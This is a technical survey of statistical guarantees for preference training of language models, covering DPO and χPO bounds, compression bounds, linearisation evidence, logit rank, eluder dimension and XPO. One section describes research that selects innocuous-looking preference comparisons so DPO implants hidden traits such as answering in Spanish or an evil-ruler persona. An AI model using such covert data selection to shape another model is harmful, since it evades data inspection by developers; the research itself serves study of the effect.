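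√(C_π̂·E) − β·C_π̂/2 ≤ E/(2β).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the coverage of π̂. A KL penalty cannot remove this dependence, because a policy's KL divergence is at most log C_π, and √C_π exceeds any constant multiple of log C_π once C_π is large enough.

What remains is of order √(C*·E) + β·C* + E/β. Setting β to √(E/C*) makes all three terms equal, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max·e^(2·R_max)·√(C*·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

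J is the expected reward without a penalty, and V_max is the largest difference in implicit reward that any policy in the class assigns to two responses. V_max is 2·R_max at best. The right β depends on C*, which the developer does not know. A β chosen without using C* still works, but C* then appears squared under the root.

### DPO with a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues start from the same idea as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the least favourable reward function and picks the policy with the highest score. Their theoretical algorithm penalizes reward functions that fit the labels badly instead of ruling them out, and it measures each policy against a baseline policy.

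This max-min problem is hard to solve for a language model. If the maximum and the minimum can change places, however, the inner problem has the same closed form as in DPO's derivation, and the whole algorithm reduces to

DPO loss + η·β·(average of −log π(y|x) over responses from the baseline policy).

The second term is ordinary supervised training. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. For example, if the dataset has a single comparison, in which response a beats response b, DPO can minimise its loss by setting the probability of b to zero, however it divides the remaining probability between a and a third response, c. The supervised term helps by pushing all of that probability to a.

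Their bound for the max-min algorithm is of order e^(2·R_max)·(C² + 1)·√(log(N/δ)/n), plus a term for the target policy's KL divergence from π_ref. N is the covering number of the reward class. C is a coverage coefficient that takes the reward class into account, and it can be far smaller than a ratio of probabilities. For example, suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), as in an example by Song and colleagues, and the data only compares the second with the third. The first response never appears, so C_all is infinite, and so is C* for a policy that always gives that response. But with a linear reward, the first response's reward advantage over the third is twice the second's, so C is 2 when the third response is the baseline. Sharing parameters therefore reduces the coverage a method needs as well as the number of policies to count.

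Exchanging the maximum and the minimum requires a reward class that is convex or close to it. A linear class qualifies because the average of two linear rewards is another linear reward, but the average of two neural networks' outputs is not generally the output of a third network with the same architecture. Huang and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which the class contains only the true and the false reward. The two resulting policies assign the same probabilities to every response in the data, so the supervised term is the same for both, and the learner may still choose Rare B. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, both rare responses would have a reward of 0.5 and offer no gain over the safe one. With β = 0.05, the policy for that average gives the safe response 99.8% of the time.

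So the max-min algorithm has a guarantee for general reward classes, while the version that developers can run inherits it only for convex ones.

### What the theorems still assume

All of these results assume realizability. For χPO, Π must contain the policy that maximises the penalised objective over all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent. The union bound depends on this because it compares every wrong policy with a correct one in the same class. The theorem does not cover the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowers the reward because its single parameter cannot fit every comparison. The required policy also depends on β, and the best β depends on n, so a class that satisfies the assumption for one dataset may fail it for a larger one. Huang and colleagues avoid this by building the policy class from a reward class that contains r*.

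χPO also needs π_data to equal π_ref. Its penalty measures how far a policy strays from π_ref, while the reward error depends on how far it strays from π_data. If the two differ, the penalty and the error no longer cancel. Barla and colleagues make the same kind of objection to the supervised loss, which needs a baseline policy that the data covers well. That condition is milder than it sounds. If both responses in each pair come from π_data, no response can be more than twice as common among the preferred responses as in the data overall, so the preferred responses always make a well-covered baseline, even when GPT-4 wrote them. The theory does treat the average over the baseline as exact, whereas a dataset supplies only a sample.

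The Bradley-Terry model is essential too. Huang and colleagues consider preferences that no reward function can explain, such as cycles, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They construct a case with only two candidate preference models and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For any algorithm and any dataset size, in one of the two models another policy beats the returned policy at least 53% of the time, averaged over datasets. They prove a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO, but under a stronger coverage condition.

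### Real sizes in the general bounds

A table is also a policy class, so the general bounds apply to it. If each entry is a 16-bit number, log|Π| is about 11·|X|·|Y|, so the bounds again depend on the number of prompts and responses. The general theorem has one factor of |Y| where PEPO's has two, but its bound for a table is still too large to be useful.

The next table compares this with real networks. The third column shows √(log|Π|/n) for 60,000 comparisons, and the last column shows how many comparisons would reduce that factor to 0.1. C* and every other factor are set to 1.

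| Policy class, with 16-bit parameters | log\|Π\| | Square-root factor | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 10⁵ prompts and all 100-token responses | 6 × 10⁵¹⁶ | 10²⁵⁶ | 6 × 10⁵¹⁸ |
| Network with 8 billion weights | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 1,200 | 9 × 10¹² |
| Adapter with 20 million weights | 2 × 10⁸ | 61 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Adapter with 54 weights | 600 | 0.1 | 60,000 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original network unchanged. The most popular kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix.

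Replacing the table with a network cuts the number of comparisons required by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, and the result no longer depends on the length of the responses. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1,200 is as vacuous as one of 10²⁵⁶. The bound is still vacuous when only a typical adapter is trained. With 60,000 comparisons, only a model with about 54 trainable weights would have a bound of 0.1.

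The other factors loosen the bound further. The detailed version of χPO's theorem has a constant of 68, and with R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, the bound multiplies the square root by about 1,000. Even for a class of just two policies, the bound with 60,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05 is 7.9. Telling two policies apart with that many labels is usually easy, so much of this looseness comes from the proof. Sharper constants would help for a small class, but they could not offset a factor of 1,200.

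### Bounds based on compression

Counting all 2^(16d) settings loosens the guarantee by including networks that fine-tuning would never reach. The union bound can instead give policies unequal shares of the failure probability δ, as long as the developer fixes the shares before seeing the data. The bound for a selected policy then depends on the logarithm of one over its share, instead of log|Π|. PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, are based on this idea. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they are most useful when the policy class is large but the good policies lie close together.

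One way to assign the shares is by description length. If a developer can describe the change from the starting model in B bits, the penalty is about B·log 2. A short description is possible only if fine-tuning changes the model in a simple way.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pre-trained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), extended them to models with 70 billion parameters by treating tokens instead of whole documents as data points. It notes that the models with non-vacuous bounds in the first paper wrote poor text, so it was unclear what the bounds meant for better models. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025),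 good bounds of this type still required developers to compress the model or quantise it (round its weights to a few possible values).

The closest result to preference training concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters on new prompts. With m training prompts and k sampled answers to each, accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the accuracy on the training prompts minus

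(1 + 1/√k)·√((B·log 2 + 2·log B + log(2/δ))/(2m)).

The number of possible responses does not appear in the guarantee because the proof rewrites how the model samples text. At each step, the model adds random noise to every token's score and chooses the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. If the noise is drawn in advance, the response is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, so the proof can treat the noise as one more part of the input.

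Getting B small enough took three stages. The first trained a LoRA adapter of ordinary size with reinforcement learning. The second trained a much smaller adapter, called TinyLoRA, to imitate it, and the third rounded each of the small adapter's weights to one of five values. Only the final adapter counts toward B, so the search for a good policy can use any number of weights. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy.

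The four training domains, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy. In the three domains with around half a million prompts, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7 to 8 points. By the formula, a penalty of that size corresponds to an update of roughly 7,000 bits, or about one kilobyte. Ordinary LoRA adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds no matter how coarsely their weights were rounded.

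No non-vacuous numerical bound is known for preference training as of December 2026, either for a reward model or for a policy. Symbolic bounds do exist. *VRM* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on how often a reward model ranks a pair wrongly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between the estimated and the true RLHF objective. One term in that bound multiplies the reward model's training error by a coefficient that depends on the trained policy, much like the coverage coefficient in the older bounds.

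Preference datasets are also small for this purpose. With 61,100 comparisons, an update of 7,000 bits carries a penalty of about 20 points. A reward model that ranked 70% of its training pairs correctly would then be guaranteed only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

A held-out test set gives a better guarantee. If a developer sets aside 2,000 comparisons and never uses them in training, the reward model's measured accuracy overstates its true accuracy by at most 2.7 points, with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a similar result for test prompts from a new distribution, and their bound doesn't depend on description length either. But a test on held-out comparisons covers only responses like those in the dataset, and a policy trained against the reward model may write different ones. If a program can check the answers, the developer can score those responses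 directly. Otherwise, without new labels on them, any guarantee for the policy still has to include a coverage coefficient.

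## Are linear features a fair description of a fine-tuned language model?

The bounds for general policy classes grow with the number of weights, which makes them vacuous for real networks. When the reward is instead linear in d known features, the error bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao is of order √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. With the 2,048 features of Llama 3.2 1B and 60,000 comparisons, that is about 0.18 if all constants are 1, which is small enough to be informative. Whether this bound applies to a real model depends on how closely fine-tuning a network resembles fitting a linear model.

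Fine-tuning could be linear because the network's features stay fixed, or because its weights move so little that its output changes almost linearly with them. The evidence is against fixed features, at least in reinforcement learning. It better supports small weight movements, but the resulting linear model has billions of features and gives no useful bound by itself.

### What a linear softmax policy describes

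A linear softmax, or log-linear, policy has the form

π_w(y|x) ∝ exp(w·φ(x,y)),

where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d numbers and training changes only the weights w. Taken literally, this describes a network whose internal layers are frozen while a linear layer on top learns.

A reward model matches this description exactly when the developer trains only a new last layer, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume.

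A language model fits the linear-feature description only one token at a time. The score of a possible next token z is w_z·φ(h), where w_z is the token's weight vector in the final layer and φ(h) is the network's vector for the text so far, h. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that essentially all modern language models have this form, known as the softmax bottleneck. In Llama 3.2 1B, the final layer has 2,048 weights for each of about 128,000 tokens, or 262 million in all.

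The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens of w_{y_t}·φ(h_t) − log Z(h_t), where h_t is the text before token t and Z(h_t) is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all possible next tokens. Z(h_t) depends on the weights and on the earlier part of the response, which soon differs between two responses to the same prompt, so these terms don't cancel the way Z(x) does in DPO's derivation. A theorem about linear softmax policies over whole responses therefore doesn't exactly describe a language model, even one with frozen features. The token-level features that Shi and colleagues use are closer to the real architecture.

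### The lazy regime

A network can also behave linearly with nothing frozen. If its weights move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, its output is close to the first-order expansion

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the change of weights, and the features are the gradients at the starting point. For example, a tiny network might compute a·b·x, with a = b = 1 and x = 1. If both weights rise by 0.01, the output rises by 0.0201 and the expansion predicts 0.02. If both rise by 0.5, the output rises by 1.25 and the expansion predicts 1, missing a fifth of the change.

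A wide network's output can change a lot while each weight moves very little. Suppose the output is the sum of a million such units divided by 1,000, the square root of their number. To raise the output by 1, each weight needs to move only about 0.0005, and the expansion is off by at most 0.00025. Theorists call training "lazy" when the expansion stays accurate throughout.

In this regime, how much one example influences another is also fixed. The inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide.

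For a policy, the same expansion gives

log π_θ(y|x) ≈ log π_ref(y|x) + ∇log π_ref(y|x)·(θ − θ_ref).

After normalisation, this is a linear softmax policy over whole responses, added to the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues use this approximation in their local analysis of DPO. But it has one feature for every trained weight. With 8 billion weights and 60,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 365, compared with 0.18 for the last layer of the smaller model. A useful bound would need the gradients to vary mainly along a few thousand directions, which a theorem has to assume or a developer has to measure.

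### Does fine-tuning stay lazy?

Much of the early evidence comes from *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023), which studied prompt-based fine-tuning, a method that turns a classification task into predicting a missing word. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026), Malladi and colleagues proved that transformers can behave like a fixed kernel under certain conditions, including that the prompt makes sense for the task. Malladi and colleagues also bounded the difference between the kernels of full fine-tuning and LoRA, and their experiments showed kernel behaviour on some tasks but not all.

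Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They then compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its linear expansion on two classification tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

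| Task | Penalty λ | Distance the weights moved | KL divergence from the linear expansion | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3 |

A stronger penalty brings the network closer to its expansion, and up to λ = 10 accuracy falls only a little. But the remaining gap is large, so the expansion is a rough guide for this model. A divergence of 0.54 is roughly the gap between a prediction of 98% and one of 53%. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance moved to less than a seventh, but reduced the divergence by only a fifth. The accompanying theorem assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, and its bound on the gap grows with training time.

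### Tests in reinforcement learning and preference tuning

Tomihari (2026) tests frozen features more directly in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. The experiments use GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model as the true reward. One version first trains only the final linear layer, which is the token-level linear softmax policy. This stage raised the reward very little, but training the whole network afterwards raised it substantially, with the largest gain in the first pass over the data.

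Tomihari's analysis suggests a reason. It splits the neural tangent kernel into two parts. One comes from changing the final layer and depends only on the inner product φ(h)·φ(h′) of the feature vectors for two texts. The other comes from changing the features. In Pythia-2.8B, the feature vectors for different texts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. If these inner products are never negative, rewarding a token after one text raises that token's log-probability more than any other token's after every other text. For example, rewarding "Paris" after a question about France would also push towards "Paris" after a question about cooking. The final layer alone therefore can't easily learn what suits each context. The same effect may help explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied.

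This result is evidence against frozen features, but it doesn't settle whether training is lazy, because the first-order expansion allows small changes to the features. Tomihari also applies the expansion to one training step at a time and lets the kernel change between steps, which is a much weaker assumption than a single expansion for the whole run. Training the final layer for longer might also have produced a larger gain.

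DPO may change features less than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares models before and after training on mathematical problems. In several model families, online reinforcement learning made internal activations stronger and more diverse, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. This is compatible with frozen features, but it doesn't show that a linear model would predict what DPO learns.

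*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a looser kind of stability. It cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. Stable relative influence is enough to predict which outputs a training example will affect most, but the error bounds need the kernel itself to stay constant. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a method for choosing which comparisons to label, assumes a constant kernel in its analysis but acknowledges that the underlying theory mainly covers fully connected networks and only partly extends to transformers.

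None of these tests measures how far a preference-tuned language model ends up from its own linear expansion. That measurement would show most directly whether the linear theory of DPO applies.

### Low logit rank

A different argument for linearity uses only a model's outputs. Golowich, Liu and Shetty arrange a model's logits, the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities, in a large matrix. Each row corresponds to a history h, such as a prompt, and each column to a pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is the logit of z when the model's input is h followed by f, minus the average logit over all tokens. If the columns include every possible future, a row contains everything needed to generate a continuation of h.

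The matrix has rank d if each history and each column can be given a list of d numbers so that every entry is the inner product of its history's list and its column's list. The softmax bottleneck guarantees a low rank only when the future is empty. For longer futures, the architecture allows a rank that grows exponentially with length, so a low rank would be an empirical finding about what models learn.

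The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from existing text. For each future, they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, which reduced the matrix from about 10 trillion entries to 5 billion. They tested OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer, on text that included Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code.

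They then computed the singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the other matrices. The 1/2 threshold matters because the squared error of a rank-r approximation is the sum of the remaining squared singular values. That sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if α is above 1/2, in which case a fixed rank can reach any given accuracy for a matrix of any size. Below 1/2, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had α of about 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

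With α so close to the threshold of 1/2, a fixed rank can still be enormous. The relative error falls as r^(1/2−α), which is r^(−0.036) for OLMo-7b, so halving it takes about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues observe that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as they use more histories and futures. Their samples are a tiny part of the full matrix, and a small further decline could take α below 1/2.

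Despite this slow convergence, the structure is strong enough to generate text. Researchers expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated histories, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for those histories. At each of 15 tokens, the result was closer to the real model than an earlier training checkpoint was. Histories made of randomly shuffled tokens also worked, though less well. However, finding the weights required querying the model on the target prompt.

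### Learning a model from its logits

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, uses this structure to prove that an algorithm can produce a close copy of any model with approximately logit rank d. The running time and the number of queries grow polynomially with the vocabulary size, the length of the text and d. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of texts.

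For each position in the text, the algorithm keeps a list of basis histories and a list of test futures. It approximates the logits for any other history as a weighted sum of those for the basis histories, with weights chosen to match the logits on the test futures. It then samples new futures from the original model and checks whether the approximation holds on them. If a future reveals an error, the algorithm adds that future to the test list and starts again. Each added future covers a new independent direction, and a d-dimensional space has only d of these, so this happens about d times per position, ignoring logarithmic factors.

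A simple update to the weights could multiply their size by about d with every token. Golowich and colleagues prevent this by solving a linear program that fits the weights for all positions so far at once and caps each at 2.

The algorithm needs logit queries, meaning it must be able to submit any text and see the score of every possible next token. Samples alone are not enough, partly because even models of logit rank 2 can encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from samples. Samples also contain almost no information about rare tokens. Suppose one model gives two tokens logits of 0 and −100, and another gives them 0 and −50. In practice, both models will always produce the first token. But if a weighted sum multiplies these logits by 0.02, they become 0 and −2 or 0 and −1, which give the second token a probability of 12% or 27%. The algorithm needs the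 original logits to tell which is right.

The theorem also requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice. It assumes an error of d^(−C) at rank d, for some sufficiently large constant C. In a test on OLMo2-1b, the average error in the logits fell as d^(−0.1), so going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduced it by only 37%. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 copy of a small story-writing model, and the copy wrote readable sentences.

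This theorem is about copying an existing model, while preference training has to find a policy that nobody has yet. A developer can query the logits of π_ref but not those of π*, and the labels reveal only which of two complete responses a person preferred. So the theorem gives no sample complexity for RLHF or DPO.

### Linear structure in preference data

The closest link between low logit rank and preference tuning is *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026). It considers models that receive a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "respond in Spanish", before the user's prompt x. The hypothesis is that

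log π(y|x,s) ≈ ψ(x,y)·φ(s),

with vectors of around 10,000 dimensions. This has the form of a linear softmax policy, with ψ(x,y) as the features and φ(s) as the weights. In this picture, changing the system prompt changes only the weights.

Aden-Ali and colleagues use the hypothesis to select training data. For each comparison in a preference dataset, they measure how much the system prompt increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. By the hypothesis, this score is

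(ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l))·(φ(s) − φ(∅)),

where ∅ means no system prompt. They keep only the comparisons with the highest scores. A DPO step on a linear policy moves the weights along ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l), so training on these comparisons should move the policy in nearly the same direction as the system prompt would.

Each comparison may be almost unrelated to the target behaviour. In 10,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.01 along any given direction. If each of 100,000 selected comparisons has a component of +0.01 in the target direction, those components add up to 1,000. The other components point in random directions, so their sum has a length of about 316.

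The prediction held in experiments. A model trained on the selected data answered in Spanish without any system prompt, even though the data contained no Spanish. Similar selections made models prefer an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects also appeared in model families other than the one that scored the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on data selected this way strengthens the target trait, compared with both the starting model and a model trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

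These results are good evidence that linear features describe part of how preference tuning changes a model. The features predict the direction the model moves, but a sample-complexity bound also depends on how far it moves and how large the approximation error is.

### The eluder dimension

If linear features are only an approximation, how much of the theory still holds depends on whether the learner chooses its own data. For a fixed dataset, the union-bound guarantees hold for any class that contains the right policy. For an algorithm that decides which responses to try next, what it has already seen must also limit how wrong it can be about the next response.

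The eluder dimension of a class of reward functions is the length of the longest list of inputs in which every input is a surprise. An input is a surprise if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ by more than ε on this one. For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is about d·log(1/ε), because the values on roughly d inputs in different directions nearly determine the values on all other inputs. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 23.

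Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) proved in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that the eluder dimension of one-layer neural networks is at least of order ε^(−(d−1)). With the same d and ε, this bound is about 10⁹ if the hidden constant is 1.

The proof uses the reward max(0, θ·a − 0.9), where the action a and the hidden parameter θ are points on the same sphere. The reward is zero outside a small cap around θ, so an action that misses the cap rules out only the values of θ near that action. The cap covers 14% of the circle in two dimensions, about 1 part in 12,500 of the sphere in ten, and about 1 part in 7 × 10¹⁸ in fifty. The ten-dimensional figure is far below 10⁹, so 10⁹ is best read as a rate of growth rather than a count.

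*Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) shows how this weakens the standard guarantees. Earlier work bounds the total reward lost over T rounds by about √(D·T), where D is the eluder dimension. With ε = 1/T, a common choice, D is at least of order T^(d−1) for these networks, so the bound is at least of order T^(d/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can lose more than T, so the bound is vacuous for any d of 2 or more.

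A large eluder dimension shows only that this type of bound fails. But Dong and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least order ε^(−(d−2)) samples to find the best action, even when rewards contain no noise. They also show that a richer class can make an algorithm inefficient on an easy problem. If the true reward is linear but the learner searches over two-layer networks, an optimistic algorithm, which tries whatever action could still turn out best, needs exponentially many samples because it keeps testing for reward peaks that don't exist.

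These worst cases are probably very different from ordinary preference tuning. Pre-trained models already produce good responses to many prompts, so the learner seldom has to find a tiny rewarded region without any information about where it is. The hardness of the one-layer case also depends on the reward being exactly flat over most of the sphere. If the output is a smooth, strictly increasing function of θ·a, polynomially many samples are enough. The Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward meets this condition because the sigmoid never becomes completely flat.

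For general networks, Dong and colleagues aim only for an approximate local maximum, a point that small changes can't improve much. The number of samples their algorithm, ViOlin, needs to find one depends on the complexity of the reward class and not on the action dimension. But the theorem assumes noise-free rewards, and human preference labels are noisy. The paper also proves that with noisy rewards, finding even a local maximum can take a number of samples proportional to the action dimension.

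### Completeness in multi-step tasks

In tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, the learner also has to estimate the value of early actions from its estimates of later ones, and errors can build up. Much of the theory limits these errors by assuming a condition called Bellman completeness.

Suppose q(x,a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state x. The Bellman operator T computes what the value one step earlier should be, if q is right about the next step:

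(Tq)(x,a) = r(x,a) + E[max over a′ of q(x′,a′)],

where x′ is the next state. A class of value functions is Bellman complete if, for every q it contains for one step, it also contains Tq for the step before. Realizability requires only that the class contain the true optimal value function.

For example, suppose a first action of size 0, 1 or 2 leads to a state of the same size, and all the reward comes at the second step. The class for the first step contains every linear function of size. If the class for the second step contains only the true value function, with values 0, 1 and 2, the pair is complete. Adding one wrong candidate to the second class, with values 0, 1 and 4, breaks completeness because no linear function takes those values, even though both classes still contain the correct functions.

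In *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, Gene Li argues that completeness puts reinforcement-learning theory at odds with practice, because adding a function to the class can break it. Practitioners routinely make their networks larger and don't expect an algorithm to stop working because its class has gained one more function. Realizability is consistent with that expectation, since adding functions can't remove the correct one. Li also doubts that completeness holds, even approximately, outside simple linear settings. So in multi-step theory, the linear assumption both keeps the eluder dimension small and makes completeness plausible.

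Methods that search directly over policies use a similar condition, policy completeness. For every policy π in the class, the class must also contain the policy that picks the highest-value action at each step, assuming π makes all later choices. Classic algorithms improve a policy this way, one step at a time, and without the condition the improved policy may lie outside the class.

Without any such assumptions, learning can be infeasible. Consider a task with 100 steps and two actions at each step, where only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences earns a reward. A learner that sees only the final reward may have to try about 10³⁰ sequences, even though log|Π| is only about 69 for the class of all fixed sequences. This doesn't contradict the log|Π| bounds for fixed datasets, since data spread evenly over the sequences would have a coverage coefficient of 2¹⁰⁰.

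Li poses two open problems about whether realizability can replace completeness. The first is whether a learner that interacts with its environment can succeed with a realizable class of value functions if some distribution covers everything the policies might do. The second is whether a learner that can start from a given distribution with good coverage can succeed with a realizable class of policies. Li suspects the answer to the second is no, and cites other researchers who conjecture the same for the first.

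Part of the difficulty disappears if the learner can return to an earlier state and try again. Li cites a proof that realizability is then enough in the value-function version of the problem. Returning is easy when a language model writes text, because the state is the text so far and the developer can restart generation from any point. An agent that has sent an email or changed a live database usually can't go back, so the theory of multi-step learning depends more on completeness in those tasks.

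## Does "efficient" mean few labels or little computation?

The error bounds so far are stated in terms of the number of labels. With a fixed dataset, labelling is most of the work, because the responses already exist. If the model writes new responses during training, the developer needs computation to generate all of them, labels for some of them, and more computation to fit the policy to those labels. A method that needs few labels can still need an impossible amount of computation, and papers call a method "efficient" for saving either one.

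Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure labels and computation separately. T_data is the number of responses for which the learner receives a reward, and T_comp is the number of responses it draws from the model. The learner can only receive a reward for a response it has drawn, so T_comp is at least T_data. T_comp is also a lower limit on the running time, which includes fitting the policy as well. In this setting the judge gives each response a numerical score. If labellers choose between two responses instead, the same algorithms work, but T_data grows by a factor exponential in R_max.

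Whether it matters more to save labels or computation depends on who or what provides the labels. An expert's opinion may be far more expensive than generating the response. When a program checks the answer to a maths problem, the check often takes less computation than generating the answer, so using fewer labels saves little.

### One right answer in a million

Suppose exactly one answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model π_ref gives the right answer with probability 10⁻⁶. The best KL-penalised policy π* multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β). Foster and colleagues measure how well the base model covers π* by

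C_cov = the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

The single-policy coefficient C* averages this ratio over the responses of π*, while C_cov takes the worst case. C_cov is never larger than e^(R_max/β).

| β | e^(1/β) | Probability of the right answer under π* | C_cov | J_β of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 998,000 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 21,600 | 0.002 |

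At β = 0.05, C_cov is about the average number of draws from the base model needed to get one right answer. Three million draws include at least one right answer with 95% probability. At β = 0.1, C_cov is smaller only because the heavier penalty makes the goal more modest. The best policy then scores just 0.002 higher than the base model, so a developer who accepts a gap of 0.01 in J_β can leave the model as it is.

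Online DPO labels responses drawn from the current policy, so it finds the right answer only if the policy happens to sample it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration. For any β below about 0.18, they construct a problem with two responses where, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, the value Pipano and colleagues call standard for DPO.

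### XPO saves labels through optimism

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, obtains a comparison, and minimises

DPO loss + α·Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over all the responses ỹ drawn from π_ref so far. The extra term lowers the probability of what the base model usually writes, so the policy has to try something else. Liu, Lu and colleagues add nearly the same term to DPO with the opposite sign, which keeps the policy close to familiar responses when the dataset is fixed.

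The extra term makes XPO an optimistic algorithm, and the closed form for π* shows why. For every response y,

V* = r*(x,y) − β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where V* is the best achievable value of J_β for the prompt. In the example with β = 0.05, π* makes each wrong answer 486 times less likely than the base model does. A wrong answer has no reward, so V* = 0.05·log 486 = 0.309, as in the table. A policy that gives ordinary answers less probability therefore behaves as if a better answer existed somewhere. If the labels contradict this, the DPO part of the loss pulls the policy back.

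For linear softmax policies with d features, XPO comes within ε of the optimum using about d²·log(1/δ)/ε² labelled responses, however badly the base model covers π*. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 30,000 labels if all constants are 1. With the 2,048 features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, it is 1.3 billion labels. Drawing answers from the base model and labelling all of them takes three million labels, so in this example XPO's guarantee is better only when d is below about 100.

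For general policy classes, Xie and colleagues' bound for XPO replaces d² with log|Π| times a quantity called coverability, and it also grows exponentially with R_max. Coverability is the all-policy coverage coefficient under the best possible data distribution. With two responses it is at most 2, because no policy can choose either response more than twice as often as it appears in evenly split data. In the tabular setting it equals the number of responses, so XPO's bound still grows with that number.

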